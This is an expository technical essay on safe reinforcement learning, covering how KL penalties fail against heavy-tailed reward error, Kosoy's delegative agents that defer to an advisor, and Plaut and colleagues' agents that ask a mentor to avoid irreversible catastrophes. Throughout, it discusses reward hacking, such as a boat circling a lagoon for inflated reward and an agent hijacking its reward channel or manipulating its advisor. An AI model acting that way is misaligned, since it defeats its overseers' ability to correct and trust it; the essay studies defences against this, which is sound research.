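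Developers of language models usually limit a different average, the new policy's average of $\log w$, which is its KL divergence from the original model. They subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward model's score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is light-tailed, the optimal policy's true reward can be made arbitrarily high by weakening the penalty. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high observed reward while their true reward is no better than the original model's.

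A KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors when those errors have a heavy tail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error of size $x$ or more has probability $1/x^2$ under the original model. An error of at least a million then has probability $10^{-12}$. A new policy that raises this probability to 0.001 gains about 1,000 in average observed reward. Its KL divergence from the original is only about $0.001\times\ln(10^9)\approx0.02$, and 99.9 percent of its behaviour is unchanged, so its true reward hardly improves. With a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-x}$, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty would cancel the gain unless it was very weak.

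A quantiliser would prevent the change even with the heavy tail. If it keeps the top 1 percent, it can raise a probability of $10^{-12}$ to at most $10^{-10}$, because it limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one, not the average of that ratio's logarithm. A maximum ratio is therefore a much stronger restriction than a small KL divergence, although it also prevents the policy from making a rare but truly excellent action common.

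In a CRMDP, rewards are between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1 and the heavy-tailed failure can't occur in this form. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy's average overstatement of the reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ per step. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows an increase of at most 0.1. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models for language models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world data.

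## Delegating risky actions to an advisor

The quantilising agent and the agent that takes a majority vote over observed rewards both begin with a random walk. If the walk leads into a trap, the agent never gets to use what it has learned.

In Kosoy's example of a trap, an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it and the other ends all reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without help, any agent has a long-run average regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two possible worlds.

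Caution doesn't help either. Suppose a third button does nothing and gives no reward. An agent that always presses it avoids the trap but has an average regret of 1 in both worlds. To do better, the agent needs outside knowledge. If it lets someone who knows what the buttons do make the first press, and then repeats that person's choice, it has no regret in either world.

MIRI research associate Vanessa Kosoy has developed this idea into a series of regret bounds. They cover corrupt states as well as traps, as long as the advisor never leads the agent into a corrupt state.

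### Discounted regret

Kosoy's bounds weight early rewards more heavily than late ones. If the agent receives reward $r_n$ at step $n$, its discounted reward is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1, like an average. Discounted regret is the expected discounted reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. It takes the place of average regret here.

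The planning horizon is $t=1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With a horizon of one million steps, a reward a million steps away counts for 37 percent as much as a reward now, and a reward ten million steps away counts for almost nothing. Multiplying discounted regret by $t$ gives a figure comparable to total regret over $t$ steps.

The theorems concern the limit as the horizon grows. A ten-step detour reduces discounted reward by at most $10/t$, which tends to zero, but an agent that enters a trap early loses a share of all future reward that doesn't shrink. Kosoy's weaker assumption is therefore that advisors never enter traps, though they may waste time.

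The agent may use a different policy for each horizon $t$. If a fixed policy enters a trap with probability $p$, its total regret is at least of order $pt$, which is linear in $t$. An agent designed for a known $t$ can be more careful when $t$ is larger, so that $p$ shrinks and $pt$ grows more slowly than $t$. The designers must therefore choose the horizon in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if they run the agent for much longer than planned.

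### Two settings with an advisor

In both of Kosoy's settings, the agent has one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the advisor chooses an ordinary action, which takes effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees both the advisor's choice and the result.

Delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) and delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) differ in who sees the reward. In DIRL, which Kosoy introduced in the forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor sees it. The agent has to infer what is worth doing from the advisor's choices, so DIRL is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In DRL, the agent sees the reward too. Kosoy (2017) introduced DRL in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* because DIRL requires a lot of the advisor.

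The DIRL advisor must know the environment and the reward, and must make costly mistakes very rarely. Let $\ell(a)$ be the discounted reward lost by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The advisor's probability $P(a)$ of choosing $a$ must satisfy

$$P(a)\;\le\;e^{-\beta\,\ell(a)}\,\max_{a'}P(a')$$

where $\beta$ measures how rational the advisor is. The theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$ as the horizon gets longer.

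Suppose there are three buttons: a trap, an idle button that gives nothing, and a good button that gives 1. The horizon is a million steps and $\beta$ is 100,000. Pressing the trap loses almost everything, so $\ell$ is about 1 and the advisor presses it with probability at most $e^{-100{,}000}$. Pressing the idle button wastes one step in a million, so $\beta\ell$ is only 0.1. The advisor can therefore satisfy the condition with only a slight preference for avoiding small losses, pressing the good button 52.5 percent of the time and the idle one 47.5 percent.

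An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have an average regret of 0.475. If it instead delegates 10,000 times and then always presses the button the advisor pressed most often, it can expect about 5,250 presses of the good button and 4,750 of the idle one during delegation. The difference of 500 is five standard deviations, so the agent will almost certainly choose correctly. Its total regret from delegating is about 4,750, which makes its average regret about 0.005 over the horizon. In larger environments, the agent may also need to delegate later, because it may reach an unfamiliar state at any time.

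### How often the agent should delegate

The DIRL agent delegates when every available action has an expected loss above a threshold. With a low threshold, the agent delegates often and may lose reward each time because the advisor is not a perfect optimiser, while a higher threshold lets the agent make more mistakes of its own. A reader explains in a comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how balancing these losses gives the exponent two thirds.

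It is easiest to follow when losses are measured in units of reward and $\beta=t$, which roughly holds for an advisor who considers only the next reward. Let $x$ be the threshold.

1. When the agent acts alone, it expects to lose at most $x$ per step. Over the horizon, this adds up to at most $tx$.
2. When the agent delegates, the hypotheses it is considering make different predictions about the advisor's choice, and the probabilities differ by something of order $x$. Telling them apart takes about $1/x^2$ observations, just as it takes about 10,000 tosses to detect that a coin is biased by one percentage point.
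3. Each delegation loses an amount of order 1, so delegating loses about $1/x^2$ in total.

The two losses are equal when $tx=1/x^2$, which gives $x=t^{-1/3}$ and makes each loss $t^{2/3}$. The table shows the losses at other thresholds for a horizon of one million steps, leaving out constants and the number of hypotheses.

| Threshold | Loss from acting alone | Delegations, and loss from them | Total loss |
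|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 0.03 | 30,000 | 1,100 | 31,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.003 | 3,000 | 111,000 | 114,000 |

With the balanced threshold of 0.01, the agent delegates on about 10,000 of the million steps. For other values of $\beta$, all the losses are $t/\beta$ times as large, so discounted regret is of order $t^{2/3}/\beta$. The theorem therefore requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

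Kosoy notes that adding a penalty for every delegation would not change the proof much. If each delegation reduced the reward by an extra 5, for example because the advisor is busy, the extra loss in the table's third row would be 50,000, and a higher threshold would be better.

### Delegation when the agent sees the reward

In DRL, the agent can judge for itself how rewarding an action is, as long as the reward channel works. It needs the advisor mainly to learn which actions are safe. The advisor therefore only has to be "sane", which means two things:

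- It never takes an action that loses long-term value, that is, a share of discounted reward that stays above zero as the horizon grows.
- In every state, it takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above some fixed number $\varepsilon$.

If all actions are safe, an advisor that chooses at random among ten of them is sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. Such an advisor would be useless in DIRL, because its choices contain no information about the reward.

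The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each one combines a transition function with a description of how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. In her 2019 paper, Kosoy spells out the algorithm, which extends posterior sampling, a method that acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis instead of the most optimistic one:

1. Divide time into intervals of $L$ steps. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability.
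2. At each step, find the best long-term action under that hypothesis. If the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still in play, the action counts as safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis drawn for the current interval, take any safe action until the interval ends, or delegate if there is none.

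The agent can't enter a trap as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis. Any action it takes without delegating is one that the advisor might take under that hypothesis, and a sane advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The agent doesn't have to see the advisor take the same action in the same state first, because it generalises through its hypotheses. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

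The agent discards improbable hypotheses because, if it retained them all, it would keep delegating whenever any one of them implied danger. This risks discarding the true hypothesis, but the probability of ever doing so is at most $(N-1)\eta$.

When the agent delegates because its preferred action may be unsafe, the hypothesis it drew has probability at least $\eta$, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes the action with probability above $\varepsilon$. Under some other hypothesis, also with probability at least $\eta$, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore gives the agent information of order at least $\eta\varepsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty over the $N$ hypotheses is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$. For ten hypotheses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.032$, $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ is about 720.

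### The three-quarters exponent

Let $A$ be the number of actions and $\tau$ roughly the reward that a mistake can cost when it isn't fatal. Up to a constant, Kosoy bounds discounted regret, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, by

$$\eta N+\frac{\tau}{L}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln N}{t\,\eta}}+\frac{L\ln N}{t\,\eta^2}\left(\frac1\varepsilon+A\right)$$

The terms have different causes:

- $\eta N$ comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis.
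- $\tau/L$ comes from changing policy at the end of every interval, which may leave the agent badly placed for the next one.
- The square root comes from following the policies of wrong hypotheses until their results give them away.
- The last term comes from delegating. It counts a whole interval as lost whenever the agent delegates during it.

A larger $\eta$ reduces the last two terms but increases the first, and longer intervals reduce the second but increase the last two. With $\eta=t^{-1/4}$ and $L=t^{1/4}$, all four terms are of order $t^{-1/4}$. Total regret over the horizon is therefore of order $t^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $t^{1/4}$. Kosoy's 2017 post gives the same exponent for regret, and the 2019 paper adds the other factors and the count of delegations.

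| | DIRL | DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reward | The advisor | The advisor and the agent |
| Environments | General | Finite MDPs |
| Total regret | $t^{2/3}$ | $t^{3/4}$ |
| Total regret for a million steps | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| Delegations | $t^{2/3}$ | $t^{1/4}$ |
| Delegations for a million steps | 10,000 | 32 |

The numbers leave out every factor except $t$, and the DIRL column assumes an advisor with $\beta$ proportional to $t$. DRL has the weaker regret bound, since it assumes much less about the advisor, but it takes up far less of the advisor's time. (Work on mentors also tries to keep the number of questions small.)

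The factors left out of the table are large. A worst-case bound costs another factor of $N$, and after choosing the best $\eta$ and $L$ it becomes

$$\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+A)(\tau+1)}{t}\right)^{1/4}$$

again up to a constant. For ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=10$, the expression falls to 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about 3.5 trillion steps. Ten hypotheses is very few for an agent that knows little about its environment. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for later work.

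### Corrupt states as zero-reward traps

So far, the DRL agent can trust the reward it sees. To deal with corruption, Kosoy lets each hypothesis also specify which states are corrupt. In those states, both the observed reward and the advisor may be unreliable, for instance because the agent has hijacked the reward channel or manipulated the advisor.

The algorithm needs only one change. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces all corrupt states with a single state that has zero reward and no exit. The agent then avoids corruption as it avoids any other trap, without having to work out the true reward of a corrupt state.

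The theorem holds if every hypothesis satisfies these conditions, which Kosoy calls local sanity:

1. The agent starts in an uncorrupted state.
2. In an uncorrupted state, the advisor takes no action that could lead to a corrupt one.
3. In an uncorrupted state, the advisor takes no action that loses long-term value.
4. In an uncorrupted state, the advisor takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Such an action may lose reward of order $1/t$ at most.
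5. In every uncorrupted state, some action that loses even less, of order $1/t^2$ at most, is certain not to lead to a corrupt state.

The last condition, which concerns the environment more than the advisor, ensures that the agent can earn nearly as much as the best policy without entering a corrupt state. None of the conditions restrict what the advisor does once a state is corrupt.

If two hypotheses fit the agent's history and both treat the present state as uncorrupted, they must also give that state the same reward. The agent may be unsure where the reward channel is faulty, but not about what a reading means where the channel works.

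By condition 5, the best policy earns almost as much in the modified environment, which includes the zero-reward state, as in the real one. The agent earns at least as much in the real environment as in the modified one, because no true reward is below zero. Its regret in the real environment is therefore at most slightly larger than its regret in the modified one, which is of order $t^{3/4}$. For a countably infinite set of hypotheses, Kosoy proves that discounted regret still tends to zero under each hypothesis, but gives no rate.

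### The lagoon with an advisor

In the boat race, the lagoon has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while racing has a true reward of 0.8. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the lagoon is corrupt, so the advisor never enters it. Under the second, nothing is corrupt and circling is the best policy, so the advisor enters the lagoon one time in ten when it can. The advisor sometimes races under both hypotheses, so racing counts as safe.

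When the agent draws the second hypothesis, it plans to enter the lagoon. It can't be sure that this is safe, so it delegates to the advisor at the entrance. If the lagoon is corrupt, the advisor steers past it, and each time this happens the odds of the second hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9. With a horizon of a million steps and $\eta=0.032$, the agent discards that hypothesis after the advisor has steered past the lagoon 33 times. From then on the agent races, without ever having entered the lagoon.

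Every agent that relied on observed rewards alone failed because of the reversed twin, in which the lagoon's reading is right and the course's reading is inflated. In this setting, condition 1 rules out the twin if the boat starts on the course, because the boat would then start in a corrupt state. The advisor's behaviour shows whether the lagoon is corrupt too.

This depends on the advisor never entering the lagoon by mistake. If it does so in 2 percent of delegations, the chance of at least one mistake in 33 delegations is 49 percent. Under the first hypothesis, such a mistake is impossible, so a single one reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero. The agent then concludes that nothing is corrupt and circles in the lagoon forever, with an average regret of 0.8. Hypotheses that allow for rare mistakes would avoid this wrong conclusion, but they would violate condition 2, so the theorem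 wouldn't apply.

According to MIRI, DRL ensures under certain assumptions that nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice channel, and also protects the agent from harmful changes to itself. The word "ever" is slightly too strong for the algorithm described above, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis and then enter a corrupt state. The probability of this tends to zero as the horizon grows. With ten hypotheses, a horizon of a trillion steps and $\eta = t^{-1/4}$, it is at most about 0.9 percent.

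DIRL instead requires that some nearly optimal policy can avoid corruption for much longer than the planning horizon. Until corruption happens, the advisor has to act as if everything afterwards would go as badly as possible. Kosoy considers this much too strict, because by the time corruption happens, the agent may have learned enough to notice it and carry on without advice.

### What the advisor has to know

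In both DIRL and DRL, the advisor must in some sense know the true environment, since it avoids traps it has never been in. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that this is unrealistic for a human advisor but argues that no guarantee is possible without it. If the same action is a trap in one environment and necessary in another, and nothing distinguishes the two environments beforehand, someone must already know which one the agent is in.

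The post also proves a version for advisors who have only beliefs about the environment. The agent must regard these beliefs as calibrated, meaning that if it learns that the advisor gives an environment a probability of 30 percent, it assigns the same probability. In the long-horizon limit, the agent then does as well as possible, judged by the advisor's beliefs. If the advisor is wrong about which button is the trap, the agent will press the trap too. Kosoy argues that designers can't expect more than this, and that running such an agent would still be the best strategy from their point of view.

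### Catastrophes that the advisor cannot prevent alone

A sane advisor is hard to find when danger is already present. If every step until someone intervenes carries a small chance of a disaster that ends all reward, each wasted step loses long-term value. A sane advisor would therefore have to take the best possible countermeasures without delay, and an advisor who can do that has little need for the agent.

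Kosoy's extension of DRL divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where the catastrophe may still happen, and ones where the danger has passed. Once the danger has passed, the advisor must be sane as before. In a dangerous state, each step may carry a probability $\delta$ that the catastrophe happens or the advisor makes a serious mistake. Apart from these events, the advisor must still avoid losing long-term value and take the right countermeasure with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

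Let $m$ be the expected number of steps the best policy needs to end the danger. When catastrophes are frequent compared with the planning horizon, and $m$ is small compared with it, discounted regret is of order

$$\delta\,m^{1/4}\,t^{3/4}$$

One can read this as a number of steps multiplied by a risk per step. By the usual DRL argument, the agent's discounted regret is of order $(m/t)^{1/4}$ if no catastrophe happens, so it spends about $t\,(m/t)^{1/4}=m^{1/4}t^{3/4}$ extra steps in danger. With a horizon of a million steps and $m=10$, this is about 56,000 steps, so the guarantee is useful only if $\delta$ is well below one in 56,000.

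Kosoy gives an example in which a secret code of $n$ binary digits averts the catastrophe, but confirming a wrong code causes it immediately. The advisor can't find the code and types or deletes digits at random, but it recognises the right code when it sees it. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can type in each one and then delegate to the advisor, which decides whether to confirm it. The code can be thought of as a plan that the advisor would approve but couldn't have come up with.

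In this example, the horizon grows as $n^6$ and the risk per step falls as $n^{-5}$. For a code of 30 digits, the advisor alone needs on the order of a billion steps, but the catastrophe happens after about 24 million on average, so the advisor will almost certainly be too late. The agent's probability of catastrophe is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, which tends to zero slowly. Leaving out constants, this bound is 0.43 for 30 digits and reaches 0.1 only for 10,000 digits. The agent may do far better than the bound, since typing in a few candidates takes little time.

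MIRI points out that standard DRL doesn't support this kind of result because it makes stricter assumptions about the advisor. The extension still requires the advisor to recognise good countermeasures and to judge correctly what is safe once the danger has passed.

### Objections about exploration and gradual corruption

In an online exchange with Kosoy, one critic doubted that DRL is much progress on reward hacking if its guarantee requires the advisor never to explore anywhere that corruption could occur. Kosoy replied that avoiding such states is the point, since nobody should want the agent to explore a state in which someone has scrambled the advisor's brain to make it give high rewards. The critic agreed about that case.

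The reply is convincing when the agent has nothing to gain from entering corrupt states, but less so when it has useful work to do there. For example, if the house robot's task is to clean the shower that short-circuits its sensor, the best policy for the true reward goes through a corrupt state. Condition 5 excludes this case, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

The critic also suspected that the main difficulty is finding the right set of hypotheses, and that many more hypotheses lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy doesn't think safety needs a substantially different prior. An agent capable enough to be dangerous must already have detailed models of the world, including the people in it, so modelling the advisor should add little difficulty. The theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement, since it assumes that the true hypothesis is in the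 set.

The critic also worried that the advisor might approve something it doesn't understand. For example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might build a complicated gadget that turns out to be a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that a careful advisor wouldn't build things it doesn't understand, so the agent couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor could write down its reasons before acting on a complicated plan, and the agent would have to give reasons of the same kind. Kosoy conceded that this isn't enough, because the agent could present only the arguments for a plan.

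When asked whether DRL offers any safety beyond having a person review each action, Kosoy said that the current version is more or less such a review with fewer questions. The bounds support this description. Their main result is that the number of delegations grows much more slowly than the number of steps, while the standard of safety is still the advisor's.

In practice, corruption is also a matter of degree, and a real advisor will avoid most but not all of it. Kosoy agreed that the model is extremely simplified in this respect. A later version of DIRL allows for partial corruption, in which the advisor becomes less reliable without becoming useless. For DRL, Kosoy suggested borrowing from quantilisation. If the advisor's own behaviour leads to corruption only slowly, so will the behaviour of an agent that makes nothing much more likely than the advisor does. Quantilal policies impose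 this kind of limit. The agent would then aim for the best policy within the limit, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

### Which environments the results cover

In a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This would be a serious flaw, because such environments contain no traps. Cohen pointed to a step in the proof that discards all states the agent can't reach, and remarked that only one state might remain.

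The objection seems mistaken. The proof discards only states that the agent can't reach from its starting state, which don't affect the reward it can get. In the two-button world, the agent can reach the trap from the start, so the trap stays in the model even though the agent can't leave it. Cohen had a better case for questioning the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to environments with episodes. UCRL2's bound, for example, covers a single run in which the environment never resets. Kosoy's 2019 paper is more accurate than the post because it also mentions bounds that assume there are no traps.

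The restriction to finite MDPs matters more, and Kosoy has shown with a counterexample that a merely sane advisor isn't enough in arbitrary environments. In the counterexample, the agent can press button $a$ or button $b$ as often as it likes and then press $c$ to commit. It receives no reward until it commits. If it commits after $k$ steps, it receives rewards only during the next $k$ steps. The frequency of these rewards equals the share of $a$ among the earlier presses in one world and the share of $b$ in the other.

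The best policy presses the right button for about as long as the planning horizon and then commits. Each wrong press lowers the later reward by only about one step's worth. This loss is minor, so a sane advisor may choose between $a$ and $b$ by tossing a coin. The advisor then behaves identically in both worlds, and so does the environment until the agent commits. By then, the agent can't change its earlier presses. If a share $f$ of them were $a$, the agent loses a fraction $1-f$ of the available reward in the first world and $f$ in the second, so it loses at least half in one of them.

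Many small losses add up to an irreversible one because the environment's state records the number of earlier presses. A finite MDP can't store an unlimited count. In a finite MDP, an agent that takes only actions that preserve long-term value can still earn as much in the long run as it could at the start, no matter how many of them it takes.

Kosoy believes the theory extends beyond finite MDPs, at least to environments with finitely many states that the agent can only partially observe. For arbitrary environments, one could require the advisor to avoid small losses far in the future, but Kosoy suspects this might be too much to ask.

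## Asking a mentor for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and its regret bound covers only finite MDPs. Outside such models, an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. Their agent asks a mentor what to do whenever it has no similar case to go by. They also change the objective to getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

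### Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them

In each round, the agent sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers describing its situation, and takes an action. The payoff $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of the payoffs, which the agent tries to maximise.

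Suppose an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. If the payoff is 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the agent's average regret compared with a perfect mentor is only 0.001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the agent would have to reduce the risk per round to about one in 100,000, or to about one in 100 million for a run of a million rounds.

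Write $m(x)$ for the mentor's action on input $x$. Regret over $t$ rounds is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(x_i,m(x_i))-\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(x_i,a_i)$$

This regret compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best policy, so low regret means little if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

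Sublinear regret is far too weak a goal here. If the agent loses a total of $\sqrt t$ in payoff, spread evenly over $t = 10^6$ rounds, it loses 0.001 per round and survives with probability about $e^{-1000}$. The total loss has to tend to zero as the horizon $t$ grows. This is possible because the agent, like Kosoy's, knows $t$ in advance.

The proof uses the fact that if the mentor's payoff is at least as high as the agent's in every round, the difference between the products of their payoffs is at most the difference between the sums. In the example with 1,000 rounds, these differences are 0.63 and 1. An agent that keeps its summed losses close to zero therefore also keeps its extra risk of catastrophe close to zero.

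### Similar inputs

Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the agent follows an answer the mentor gave for a similar input, its payoff is close to what the mentor would get. Suppose the boat is on the canal with the one-way weir, and $L$ is 0.01 per metre. Following an answer the mentor gave five metres away then adds at most 0.05 to the risk in that round.

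This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $t$, worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is slightly risky in the middle and safe at the edges. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. With a million rounds, 100 questions, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,900 sections and has to guess there. It guesses wrong in about 495,000 rounds, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. These risks add up to about 12.4, which leaves a survival chance of about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

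The safe actions in this example follow no pattern, but even a simple pattern doesn't help without local generalisation. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in only one of the 10,000 sections and action 0 in all the others, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With 100 questions, the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of asking in that one section, but about 100 of the million inputs fall inside it. Plaut and colleagues show that regret tends to 1 in this case too.

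### Mentors whose policy can be learned

The positive result combines local generalisation with a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be learnable in the standard online model, where a learner finds out the right action after every round and mistakes are never catastrophic. There are two ways to satisfy this condition for policies with two actions:

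- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force even the best learner to make, if some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. In this case, the adversary can't pick exact inputs, only a distribution that makes no set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as a uniform distribution would.

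The class of policies that turn the boat back if the weir is closer than some threshold has VC dimension 1, because no such policy turns back at the farther of two positions and goes on at the nearer one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick a position in the middle of the range where the threshold may still lie.

The algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy a weight. Each round then works as follows:

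1. The agent draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
2. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it looks through stored answers for a case where the mentor chose the proposed action on an input within a distance $r$ of the present one. If it finds one, it takes the action.
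4. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.

The third step compares only answers that recommend the same action. If the proposed action is to go on but every nearby answer from the mentor was to turn back, the agent asks the mentor, no matter how familiar that part of the canal is.

Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the loss from each mistake to $Lr$. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor at random in a tenth of the rounds and makes about 100 mistakes. The distance $r$ is 0.0001, so the total added risk is about $0.01L$.

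Let $d$ be the VC or Littlestone dimension and $W$ the largest distance between two inputs. Up to constants, the theorem gives

$$\text{regret: } \frac{dL}{\sigma}\,t^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log t \qquad\quad \text{questions: } t^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac d\sigma\log t+W^n\Big)$$

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the bounds do not depend on $\sigma$. With more than two actions, the agent learns separately for each action whether the mentor would take it, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

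The regret bound should probably contain $\log^2t$, because substituting the chosen settings into the paper's more general theorem gives that factor. The corrected bound still goes to zero, but it takes longer to become useful. With $n=1$ and every other factor set to 1, it is above 1 for a million rounds, which guarantees nothing. For a trillion rounds, it is about 0.08. The list of policies can also be enormous. For a class of VC dimension 5, two-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the paper's upper bound on its length is about $10^{32}$.

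For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the inputs into intervals of width $1/g$, asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters and reuses the answer there. After $t/g$ rounds in an interval, it splits the interval in half. The half that contains the earlier question keeps its answer, and the agent asks again only if an input falls in the other half. The agent can make mistakes only in intervals where the mentor's action changes. If the mentor's policy has at most $K$ stretches, each with a single action, regret is at most $2LKt/g^2$, and the agent asks at most $(W+4)g$ questions.

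The boat's mentor has a single threshold, so $K=2$. With $L=W=1$, a million rounds and $g\approx31{,}600$, the added risk of catastrophe is at most 0.004, and the agent asks at most about 158,000 questions. These bounds hold even if an adversary picks every input. The threshold policies are therefore learnable here, although they aren't learnable against such an adversary in the standard model.

### False payoffs and false answers

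The agent observes its inputs and the mentor's answers, but never a payoff. Plaut and colleagues chose this design because people can observe whether a catastrophe happens, but not how likely it was. Under this design, the payoffs don't affect the agent's behaviour, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalisation. A false reading in the lagoon can't mislead the agent, because it doesn't use the reading. It enters the lagoon if it has learned that the mentor would.

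The No Free Lunch theorem still applies to regret against the best policy. If a mentor gives the same answers in an environment and in its reversed twin, the agent behaves the same way in both. It stays close to the mentor each time, but the mentor's policy may be the worst one available in one of them. The agent's protection against corruption therefore comes entirely from what the mentor knows.

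The risk of corruption therefore shifts to the mentor's answers. The theorems assume that the mentor answers every question with the action of one fixed policy, and they don't cover answers that are sometimes false. If an intruder replaced the mentor and answered according to another policy in the class, the theorems could still apply, but they would guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the intruder.

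Occasional false answers undermine the proof. Suppose the mentor answers "turn back" just above the weir, but the agent receives "go on" and stores it. If the agent later proposes to go on near that point, the proposal passes the similarity check, although the risk may be far greater than $Lr$. If one answer in 10,000 is false, an agent that asks 100,000 questions stores or learns from about ten false answers, and a single one could send it over the weir. The theorems also don't cover faults that make the agent misread its own position.

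### Earning reward in irreversible environments

An agent that never acts avoids irreversible mistakes but accomplishes nothing. The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions can keep both its regret in total reward and its number of questions to a mentor sublinear, in a single run without resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even with infinitely many states.

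Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting state, minus the agent's. Local generalisation now applies to transitions. If the agent takes the action that the mentor would take in a nearby state, the probability of any set of next states changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

The proof has three stages. The numbers are for one-dimensional states, a million steps and $L=1$, without constants and logarithms:

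1. A learner that hears the mentor's action after every step makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. If it hears the answer in only $k$ randomly chosen steps, the bound becomes $dt/k$. With $k=31{,}600$ and $d=1$, it makes about 32 mistakes.
2. The agent also asks whenever it has no stored answer in favour of the proposed action within a distance of 0.001. This adds on the order of 1,000 questions. Each remaining mistake shifts the transition probabilities by at most 0.001, so all 32 together shift them by at most 0.032.
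3. At any later step, the probabilities of the agent's possible states therefore differ from the mentor's by at most 0.032. Since no reward exceeds 1, the agent loses at most about 0.032 per step by being in worse states, or 32,000 in total. The mistaken actions themselves add at most another 32.

In the third stage, the total shift in probabilities is multiplied by $t$, because an irreversible mistake can reduce reward at every later step. Regret is therefore sublinear only if the total shift itself tends to zero, which is why the earlier goal had to be so strict.

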